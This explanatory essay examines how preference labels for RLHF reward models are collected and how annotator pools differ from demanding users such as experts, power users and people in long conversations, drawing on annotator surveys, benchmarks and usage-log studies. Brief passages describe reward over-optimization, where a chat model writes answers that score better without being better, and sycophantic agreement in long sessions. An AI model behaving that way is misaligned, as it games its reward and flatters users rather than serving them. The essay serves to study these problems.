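# Who labels AI answers and who uses the models hardest: the mismatch and its effect on reward models

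## What is a preference label, and how could the wrong people be giving it?

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model that can only continue a piece of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online textbook (also known as the RLHF Book), gives an example from one such raw model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Companies turn the raw model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which relies partly on people's opinions of answers. A person reads a prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. The person, who is usually paid, is an annotator,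 and the people who together produced a set of labels are an annotator pool.

Companies collect these labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The labels stand in for what users want. But annotators and users are mostly different people, and annotators may least resemble the users who make the most demanding requests.

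### One label, from the annotator to the chat model

In an invented example, a prompt asks for a letter telling a landlord that the boiler has not worked for two weeks. Answer A is short and firm, answer B is long and apologetic, and the annotator clicks on A. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) represents the resulting record as the prompt, the two answers, and a single digit for the preferred answer. Very little other information is kept. Lambert reports that annotators using an early interface built by Anthropic marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but that the training still reduced this to A or B.

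The click means that the annotator rated answer A above answer B, so the label can be sound even if both answers are wrong. The choice is not entirely a matter of personal taste, because annotators follow instructions, often long documents in which the company buying the data sets out its priorities and covers difficult cases.

Next the company trains a reward model. This is normally a language model with an altered last stage, so that it outputs one number, a score for an answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with clicks, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

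P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If the landlord letters score r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.2, the probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(1.0) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability because, as Lambert explains, only the difference between the scores matters.

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the winning answer. In the landlord case that comes to 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The push on the gap between the scores is one minus the same probability, so a click on A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and a click on B narrows it with a force of 0.73. A label that goes against the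 current scores therefore moves them almost three times as much as a label that agrees with them, whether the dissenting annotator spotted a real fault or just misread the letter. (With many labels on the same pair, the gap settles where it matches the pool's own split.)

The formula has no term for the annotator, so a housing lawyer's click counts the same as a bored student's.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the human annotators. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the chat model writes answers to a prompt, the company's reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. No annotator has read these answers. The click on A is now a small part of a scoring rule that the company applies to a huge number of new texts, on boilers and everything else. The rule only approximates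 what people want, so if training optimizes for it too hard, the chat model can end up writing answers that score better without being better, which the RLHF Book calls over-optimization.

### Where human labels stand in 2026

OpenAI established that recipe with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and companies have since largely moved on. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and code, and reinforcement learning on such checkable rewards takes a growing share of the computing. Language models now write most of the example answers that earlier projects paid people to write. LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of a person, also supply preference labels. Written principles matter too. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and describe the document as playing a "crucial role" in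 training.

Human labels are still used, though. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) says that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training". Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released with the model in June, says that it hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In October, Anthropic (2026) listed synthetic data and user data among the training material for its newer Claude Opus 5.5.

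Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the preference data comes from people. None of these documents gives a figure, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The evidence on whether companies still need human labels is mixed. In academic experiments, preference labels from AI perform about as well as human ones. Yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", according to Lambert, and a contract of around half a million dollars for it counts as small. This spending suggests that the buyers think human labels do something AI labels can't, though it doesn't prove that they do.

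Human labels are also only one signal among several. OpenAI describes weighted reward signals that cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Other signals may therefore offset a flaw in the human labels if they push the opposite way. The flaw is most likely to matter where the other signals provide little information. A program can check a sum, but not whether a legal brief is persuasive or a reply to someone in despair was wise. An LLM judge can assess both, but checking that the judge is reliable still requires reference labels from people.

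### Three groups of demanding users

Here, an expert is a person with professional training in the field of the prompt, who may have no special skill with chat models. For example, a surgeon who opens a chat model once a month might ask how long before an operation a patient with failing kidneys should stop taking a particular blood thinner. The whole exchange is two lines long, but the question is demanding because people without the training would find it hard to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

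Power users are a service's most active users. An example is an office manager who has used a model every working day for a year to draft emails, repair spreadsheets and summarise meetings. None of this work needs a specialist, and almost any annotator could judge one of the emails. But the manager has read the same cheerful opening paragraph several hundred times and knows which mistakes recur, and so might well prefer a curt answer that a newcomer would find rude.

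Another case is the long session, a conversation or AI agent run that lasts for dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Someone 200 messages into a conversation about their collapsing marriage need not be an expert in anything, and may have first tried the model last week. The next answer is hard to judge because of the history. It may seem kind by itself but also be the fortieth in a row to agree that the other spouse is to blame.

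In logs of real conversations, Sharma and colleagues found people who asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, returning each time for the next line. But Lambert notes that annotators normally give a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation, and Sharma and colleagues add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

The groups overlap, since a lawyer can work with a model all day in one long session, but it is a mistake to treat them as one population of heavy users. Hiring surgeons as annotators, for example, would help with the question about the blood thinner but not the one about the marriage.

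Another group of demanding users deliberately attacks models, for example by looking for wording that gets past the safety rules. These users are a security problem. The company is trying to refuse them what they want, so it makes little sense to ask whether the labels represent their preferences.

### Prompt mismatch and judgement mismatch

A set of preference labels contains prompts and verdicts on the answers to those prompts. Either the prompts or the verdicts can differ from those the model's users would give.

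Prompt mismatch means that the prompts annotators labelled differ from the traffic (the prompts and conversations that users send). Suppose a lawyer asks for a defence brief, but no annotator was ever shown a legal brief. The reward model will still score the draft, using whatever patterns it learned from requests for letters to landlords and other everyday prompts.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge legal work. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, which range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments and defence pleadings. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote the criteria, an automatic scorer proposed which answer was better, and only pairs on which a human checker agreed were kept. A reward model gets a pair right if it prefers the better answer, so guessing would score 50%. The best general language model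 used as a judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.85%. The best model trained specifically for scoring reached 78.25%, and one very small one scored exactly 50% on the writing tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that high-quality legal preference data is lacking and that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

Their own numbers support this only in part. All the specially trained reward models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several of the general models that beat them are far larger. A fairer comparison is between a reward model and the ordinary model it was built on. Qwen3-8B scored 75.69%, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.14%, so the preference training helped only slightly on legal tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on legal preferences and got limited and inconsistent gains, which casts some doubt on the idea that missing prompts are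 the whole problem. The Chinese text may also account for some of the weak scores.

Judgement mismatch means that annotators and users would choose different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the annotator does see the request for a legal brief, but has no legal training and only ten minutes to spare. Answer A is fluent and cites a precedent that does not exist. Answer B is legally sound but clumsily written. The annotator can't check the citation and picks A, whereas a lawyer would have picked B. Even though the prompt is typical of what users send, the label still pushes the reward model towards favouring fluent briefs with invented precedents.

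Collecting more labels from the same annotators, on a wider range of prompts, would help with prompt mismatch. With judgement mismatch, it would only give the reward model more examples of the same mistake. A company could easily add misleading labels by accident, for example by noticing that its data has no legal briefs and sending a few thousand to its usual annotators.

None of this shows how often lay annotators get briefs wrong. Cai and Li assume that users ask about topics annotators may not know, and that users are better judges of answers to their own questions. That is plausible, but they don't test it, because their experiments are about filtering out careless users. Careful readers also disagree with each other. When Huang and colleagues ran a double-blind check on 5% of their legal pairs, the human judges agreed on only about 80% of them. Disagreement between annotators and lawyers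 is therefore little evidence about the choice of annotators unless it exceeds the disagreement between careful readers.

In the same benchmark, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an LLM judge, rose from 77.84% to 86.14% when it could see a reference answer, so a fair share of its errors came from not knowing the law. The reference was less useful on the writing tasks, where it helped some judges but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68.55% to 65.32%. A brief has no single correct text to compare it with. If people are like these LLM judges, an answer key would help a lay annotator more with questions about statutes than with a brief.

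The annotator also isn't always the one who is wrong. The surgeon's question involves a medical fact that an untrained annotator can miss, but the office manager and the annotator may simply have different tastes in emails. In the long conversation about the marriage, the user's own verdict could be a worse guide than the annotator's. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

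## Who writes the preference labels?

### The first annotator pools

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, to judge answers for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a voluntary survey that 19 of the contractors answered. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's. Nearly three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), then American (17%). With only 19 respondents, one answer changes a figure by about five percentage points, and the contractors who didn't reply may have differed from those who did. OpenAI also screened candidates by comparing their choices with the researchers' own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement, so the pool probably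 shared the researchers' taste to some degree.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what the developers of six model families disclose about their training, reports that Anthropic recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later on Upwork. Anthropic kept the most prolific Mechanical Turk workers, didn't filter for agreement, and mostly let people decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. All of the workers were in the United States, 68% were White, and more than 70% had a university education. An earlier OpenAI project also relied on educated workers. *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) describes 56 contractors who usually had at least an undergraduate degree. Five of them supplied about half of the data, so the headcount overstates the variety. The workers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) came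 from many backgrounds but leaned White and American.

The early projects differed more in where their prompts came from. About 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from customers, who typed them into a test page called the Playground. At Anthropic, and later at Meta for Llama 2, annotators wrote the prompts themselves, according to Chalkidis. OpenAI's labels therefore covered some real customer use, although the median prompt was only 64 tokens (word fragments) long. Prompts that annotators invent reflect what occurs to annotators, which can easily lead to prompt mismatch.

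### What the companies disclose now

Chalkidis used the same ten questions to review each developer's papers, technical reports and system cards, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. One question was how the company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. The table gives the answers.

| Model family | What the developer published about annotators | What its later documents add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | Hiring channels, screening tests and the survey of 19 people (2022) | Nothing |
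| Anthropic Claude | Hiring channels, ethnicity, age and education of US crowdworkers (2022) | Data platforms engage the workers; a list of the kinds of task |
| Meta Llama | Tests of reading, writing and judgement for Llama 2 (2023), perhaps only for people who wrote example answers; no headcount or demographics | Nothing on selection or demographics |
| Google Gemini | A statement that some data projects consider diversity of gender, age and ethnicity | Nothing |
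| Google Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

So the public knows more about 19 contractors in 2022 than about everyone who has labelled answers for OpenAI since. Anthropic's disclosure has hardly changed either. Its 2024 card for Claude 3 and its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 list much the same three tasks for workers, but a list of tasks doesn't show whether the workers are, for example, nurses or students. No official figures show whether today's annotators resemble those of 2022, so it would be a mistake to assume that they do.

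### Scale's contributors

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), from the data supplier Scale AI, gives the best description of a recent pool. It covers people on Outlier, the platform through which Scale engages contributors for data work. Scale gives them free use of a chat application called Playground (unrelated to OpenAI's), which offers models from several companies. The application occasionally interrupts a conversation to show two answers to the latest message, one from the model already in use and one from a rival, with the models' names hidden. The user can choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad", or skip the comparison before seeing either answer. Scale uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a public ranking of models.

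Of these users, 32.3% are in Asia, 25.0% in North America, 20.4% in Europe, 11.6% in South America, 8.6% in Africa and 2.1% in Oceania. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. English accounts for 64.8% of the prompts.

Scale reports that 88.6% of the labelling pool have a college degree and 56.6% an advanced or professional one. Its definitions support only a weaker claim, that almost nine in ten have at least started university and more than half have finished a first degree. The company sorted people by their résumés, and an appendix to the report defines "college" as being currently enrolled in a college or university programme. "Professional" means having finished such a programme and working in a professional field, so a bachelor's degree is enough. Another category, "graduate", covers the 21.3% who have completed or begun a doctorate or similar research degree.

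These graduates mostly ask about ordinary things, so hiring educated people doesn't guarantee difficult prompts. General questions, small talk and requests to write something are common, while coding makes up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning problems 4.0%. A language model graded the difficulty of each prompt on five levels, and most were at the third level or below, meaning that a school or undergraduate education would be enough to answer them.

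However, the difficulty scale grades prompts only by the schooling that the answer requires, so it can miss other kinds of difficulty. The 200th message in a conversation about a collapsing marriage might well count as easy. Much of a power user's daily work would count as moderate, the third level, which includes routine professional tasks such as analysing the strengths and weaknesses of five large companies.

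Hard prompts are rare here, so they barely affect the ranking. Scale compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, which is extra computation before the model answers. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, but there were too few such prompts to give these versions an overall advantage. A developer who went by the overall ranking would conclude that extra thinking is hardly worth paying for. That may be right for most of these users, but the ones who sent the difficult prompts would get worse answers without it.

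Education hasn't cured the pool of a taste for length either. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. (Longer answers may also be better ones, and Scale accepts that something it didn't measure could explain the link.)

Scale describes the voters as casual users. About 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 supplied 95.3% of the total. But these figures count votes, which are a poor measure of use. Contributors can skip any comparison or opt out altogether (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*), so someone who works in the application all day but skips most comparisons because they are annoying would look like a casual user.

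The contributors also vote voluntarily, in a free application, on their own questions. In a paid labelling task, the same person may get a stranger's prompt, several pages of instructions and perhaps a time limit. Scale doesn't report how many of the contributors also label preference data for its customers. The report is good evidence of who is available for such work, but weaker evidence of what they do when paid.

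### Do different people prefer different answers?

Scale's pool is younger and better educated than the general public. That is a problem for a reward model only if young graduates choose different answers from everyone else. Two large studies are relevant here, and both recruited paid participants through Prolific, a company that supplies people for research.

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) and paid them £9 an hour. They included samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants talked to 21 models, often about controversial subjects, as the instructions asked, and rated up to four answers to each opening message on a slider. Only about 7% reported using a language model every day.

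The models' rankings depended on who was sampled. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this must be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings among the top ten models were very unstable across random samples of 100 people. Rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial questions and poorly when people could ask about anything.

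Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the US population tended to be less satisfied than when a representative group of 100 chose. When 100 White participants chose, the model suited the population better on average but suited non-White participants worse. A good average could also hide a loss for a minority of experts, although the study didn't look at them. Even the most popular model was the US participants' favourite in at most 45% of the four-way comparisons it appeared in, so no choice of annotators could have pleased everyone.

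The second study, HUMAINE, is much larger. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports judgements from 23,404 people in the UK and the US. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two models side by side for at least three turns, and said which was better. The researchers recruited by age, ethnicity and politics, and measured how far a model's rank within one group differed from its overall rank. Among 28 models, the average difference was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. A model from Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

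Chance also affects the ranks here, especially low in the list, where many models were too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each, so chance should affect the results for age, ethnicity and politics by similar amounts. It doesn't easily explain why the figure for age is about twice the others. The order of the two smaller effects is less certain. *HUMAINE*, Prolific's online account of the first release, reports that ethnicity divided people more than politics did, the reverse of what the paper reports.

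A shift of 2.8 places is a moderate effect. Prolific itself says the demographic differences weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the overall table and came first among older participants in both countries. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the idea that it matters whom you ask, since it sells the recruitment of specific kinds of people, but I would not dismiss the age result for that reason.

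Scale's votes may not confirm the age result. Gu reports that Gemini rises to a tie for first place among users over 50, and also in Africa and Oceania, but these are among Scale's smallest groups. Scale ranks one model above another only if their margins of error don't overlap, and fewer votes mean wider margins and so more ties. Gemini could therefore have tied for first in these groups even if users there didn't like it more than other users did.

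The two studies show that who is in a pool of raters can change its judgments, but neither compared experts with laypeople or heavy users with light ones, which are the comparisons that matter most here. HUMAINE also didn't recruit by education. Its conversations were short, with a median of six turns, and 71.5% were searches for information.

There is also evidence that demographics reveal very little about an individual annotator. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 annotators to train a Llama model to predict how particular people would rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identity number, or both.

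When the model had already seen an annotator's ratings of other texts, demographic details improved its predictions somewhat, and the annotator's identity number improved them far more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. Neither helped with annotators whose ratings the model had never seen. Much of the apparent benefit of demographics came from people with an unusual combination of traits, which effectively identified them as individuals. The model was learning how those individuals rate and very little about how their demographic groups rate.

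This result and HUMAINE's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose 55% of older people prefer answer A and 55% of younger people prefer answer B. With thousands of votes, the two groups will produce opposite rankings, yet someone who knows only a voter's age will guess that voter's choice correctly just 55% of the time. Age can therefore affect a ranking even when most disagreement is within age groups. Orlikowski and colleagues also studied ratings of single texts, mostly tweets, emails and online comments, so their result may not fully apply to choices between chat answers.

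Demographic quotas can stop a company's annotator pool from leaning heavily towards the young, but the company still needs to know how particular annotators judge.

### The conditions of the work

One annotator can also give different labels under different conditions, most clearly when the instructions change. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, and to do the reverse in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer a useful answer containing a false claim in the first phase and rank it lower in the second.

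People's preferences also depend on what they believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train InstructGPT.) The study concerned the recorded behaviour of agents, so its relevance to chat is a guess. But someone who has used a model every day for a year presumably expects different things from it than someone who first used it this morning, which might be one reason they would choose different answers.

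Annotator fatigue is an obvious possible source of bias in preference labels, but there is very little evidence that it causes any. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains how fatigue could affect a reward model. It starts from the premise that the probability of preferring an answer depends on the annotator's state, so the training data record an average over all the states in which people worked. A large dataset cancels out most of the effect if fatigue pushes annotators in opposite directions, but more data won't help if it pushes nearly all of them the same way.

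Suppose a rested annotator picks the more careful of two answers 70% of the time and a tired one only 40%, because the careful answer takes longer to read. If annotators are tired for 30% of the labels, the careful answer wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 61% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two scores and a 61% preference to a gap of 0.45, so tiredness cuts the careful answer's advantage in score almost in half.

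Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no measured effect. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and there is much less evidence about people who rank chat answers. In OpenAI's small survey, six of the 19 InstructGPT annotators agreed that the work was repetitive, and 17 thought the pay was fair.

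WebGPT and HUMAINE also don't show how many errors a tighter time limit would cause, because neither study varied the time available. A comparison in WebGPT took about ten minutes on average, because annotators had to judge long answers with sources. HUMAINE's participants took a median of about 15 minutes to complete an entire conversation and all their ratings of it.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

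Inconsistency is better documented. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record a preference, because people answer questions even when they have no opinion. They looked for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing twice, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

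In the PRISM data, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. One participant typed "Hello" three times, got the same friendly greeting back each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), Americans rated how harmful prompts were, and 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm and a reworded version of it 0.

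Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless the people with high rates had rated very few such pairs, so the median is weak evidence about the typical annotator. PRISM's slider also showed no numbers, and an opening answer appeared beside up to three others, so a greeting might deserve a lower rating when it appeared next to a better one. A preference label records which answer a person chose, and someone whose ratings vary by 20 points may still choose the same answer every time in a direct comparison.

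The more worrying claim is that inconsistency skews ratings in one direction, because such errors don't cancel out. In *PluriHarms*, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. But for this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues stopped comparing near-identical prompts and instead measured how much a person's ratings varied across all the prompts on one theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. An annotator who condemns every prompt about weapons counts as consistent on this measure, while one who separates dangerous questions about weapons from innocent ones counts as inconsistent. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect the difference between blanket strictness and careful distinctions.

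The paper's headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but this may combine two counts. An appendix lists 17 reversals when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. Together, those would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure was calculated that way, filtering alone would reverse the verdict for noticeably fewer prompts. The verdicts also concern whether a prompt is harmful, and they come from English-speaking annotators in one country. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

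Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics, education and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. Requiring degrees therefore won't help a company find consistent annotators, but it can identify some of them by repeating questions without warning. The researchers suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, and estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

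### Field, situation and stakes

Most of Scale's contributors have been to university, and so had most of the people in the small surveys from 2022. These figures give little support to the common view that poorly educated crowdworkers judge answers for highly educated users. General education level doesn't clearly separate annotators from demanding users, and perhaps it never did.

Field of work may separate them much better. A doctorate in history doesn't help someone judge an answer about blood thinners. Gu reports that Scale, which published a study of professions in January 2026, has contributors from 200 professional domains. If they were spread evenly across those domains and prompts went out at random, a specialist question would reach someone in the right field one time in 200. Companies can improve on that by sending medical prompts to doctors, or by having specialists write the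 marking criteria, as people with legal knowledge did for *LegalRewardBench*. The system cards in Chalkidis's audit don't show how often companies do this.

Labelers and users would still differ even if every prompt reached the right specialist. A surgeon who asks about a patient knows details that aren't in the prompt and will find out if the answer was wrong. Another surgeon paid to compare two answers to that prompt has only the text and faces no consequences for a mistake. The gap is probably wider when a user is 200 messages into a conversation about their marriage, because an annotator can read about their situation but doesn't share it.

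None of the studies above observed the same people in both roles, so how much these differences change the labels is still unknown. Scale is well placed to test this. It could take answers that contributors had voted on in their own conversations and pay other contributors in the same profession to label them. Its 2025 report does not include such a comparison.

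## Who sends the hardest traffic?

Annotators work in different fields from users and have nothing at stake in the answers, but this would hardly matter if users asked only for recipes and short emails. Usage logs should show what users ask for, but they hold millions of private conversations, so companies have language models grade the conversations, then publish only the totals. Most figures for how hard the traffic is therefore depend on a model's grading of transcripts, and some of that grading is poor.

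### How researchers measure difficulty

One way to identify hard prompts is to use a checklist. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists seven criteria for prompts on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. They include whether the prompt asks for a specific output, needs domain knowledge, has several parts or levels of reasoning, and requires technical accuracy. The surgeon's question about the blood thinner would meet the criteria for knowledge and accuracy but probably not those for complexity and creativity. A grader that only counted the criteria met could rate it less difficult than a request for a themed crossword.

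Required education is another common measure. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimates how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt. The average is more than 16 years for prompts that lead to an academic paper and fewer than 10 for those that lead to a recipe. But this measures how hard a prompt is to read, and Anthropic notes that prompts are often terse and informal. A surgeon's difficult question may therefore score lower than a student's easy one if the surgeon uses plainer words.

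*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty of jobs given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by how many minutes an experienced person would need to do them without AI. A small model, GPT-5-mini, estimated the times. The researchers tested its estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, so the model can tell easy programming puzzles from hard ones. But a Codeforces problem comes with everything needed to solve it, while a real request might be to fix a login page in code that only the user's colleagues understand.

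Counting tokens is an easier but worse way to measure difficulty, because it misses short questions that take years of training to answer well. Anthropic's June report matches work conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks, and finds that better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens. Yet pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those of statistical assistants, who earn roughly a third of a pharmacist's wage.

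Researchers also use models to sort conversations by type of task, assuming that analysing something is harder than looking it up, and to judge whether the chatbot completed the task. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), of Cornell University and Microsoft Research, did both in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. To label task type and subject, they followed an earlier study in which GPT-4 agreed fairly well with human labellers, but they used the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

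Completion is a much weaker measure. Hicke and Tomlinson labelled 300 conversations themselves as completed, partially completed or not completed, without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with each other on 62%. Some of that was luck. One of them chose "completed" for 54% of the conversations and the other for 83%, and two people handing out labels at random at those overall rates would have agreed about 49% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

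κ = (0.62 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.25

On the agreement scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In just over half of the disagreements, one researcher chose "not completed" and the other "completed", mostly for conversations with no real task, such as a user typing "Hi" and the chatbot asking how it can help. The model agreed with one researcher on 52% of the sample and with the other on 39%. The sample was unusually difficult because it contained equal numbers of each label. The researchers estimate agreement of 72% and 81% on ordinary traffic from the same log. They concluded that the completion label mostly reflects how concrete the user's task was.

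### Heavy and light users of Copilot

With those measures, Hicke and Tomlinson compared heavy and light users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had appeared in the previous three months, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They drew about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with at least 50 active days. The sample contained 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations.

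Over six months, light users were active on 1 to 10 days and heavy users on 26 or more. Twenty-six days is about one day a week, which is a low threshold for a power user. An office manager who uses a model every working day would far exceed it.

Heavy users held more conversations per active day, sent more messages in each, and wrote longer sentences. They also asked about different things. The table shows the share of conversations on some of the 30 subjects. Its last column covers light users of WildChat, a public chat log to which Hicke and Tomlinson applied the same labels.

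| Subject | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Law and politics | 3.4% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Heavy Copilot users brought more demanding work, but the shift was modest. Programming and the two kinds of writing together rose from about 10% of conversations to 18%. The "professional writing" label is misleading, because the instructions to the model define it as writing for academic purposes, such as essays and theses, so some of these users may be students.

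Practice explains very little of the differences between heavy and light users. Over their time on Copilot, individual users' sentences became only 6–10% longer and their completion rate rose by 0–2%. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that heavy users already differed from light ones in their first conversations.

The evidence for "first" is a little looser, because the study divides each person's active days into quarters. The earliest point for someone active on 40 days is therefore an average over ten of them, and fast learners could have finished learning by then. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that people in WildChat settle into habits of phrasing within a handful of sessions. Even so, months of further use changed people very little. If annotators are like Copilot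 users, a company can't expect a few months' practice to turn an occasional user into a power user, and would have to recruit someone who already is one.

Copilot's overall traffic changed much faster than its individual users did, because the people who joined later behaved differently. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2% in six months, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Prompts collected for labelling in April would have been a poor match for the traffic in September.

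Newcomers can also make traffic easier. Anthropic (2026) found this on Claude in its March usage report, *Learning curves*. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, partly because more casual users were signing up, and the schooling needed to understand the average prompt fell from 12.2 years to 11.9.

### Harder work without more failures

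Heavy Copilot users completed more of their tasks than light users did, both overall and within almost every type of task. Their completion rate was 19.3 percentage points higher for summaries, 7.9 points higher for analysis and 3.6 points higher for factual lookups. The clearest exception was requests for a particular website, where their rate was 4.8 points lower. If heavy users bring harder tasks, they ought to fail more often. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude's success rate falls as the work gets more complex, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

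Task complexity could lower everyone's success while heavy users still do better than light users on each kind of task. Heavy users may do better because they give clearer instructions. Selection could produce the same pattern, since people who got bad answers may have given up on Copilot and so been counted as light users.

The completion measure may also overstate heavy users' success, because it favors concrete requests whether or not the answer is any good. GPT-4o-mini could not check answers against outside sources, and it saw only the first and last 2,500 characters of any message longer than 5,000. A long legal brief with an invented precedent in the middle would probably count as completed. The Copilot figures show that heavy users asked for something definite and got something that looked like it, which is also roughly what an untrained annotator could confirm.

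*Learning curves* reports a similar pattern for people who had signed up to Claude at least six months earlier. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than other people's. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the country and the kind of use. They used Claude more for work, and their prompts needed more schooling to understand. But these results are about time since signing up, not heavy use, because someone who joined a year ago and asks one question a month counts as experienced. Claude also judged the success of its own conversations, and the data didn't include people who had tried it and left.

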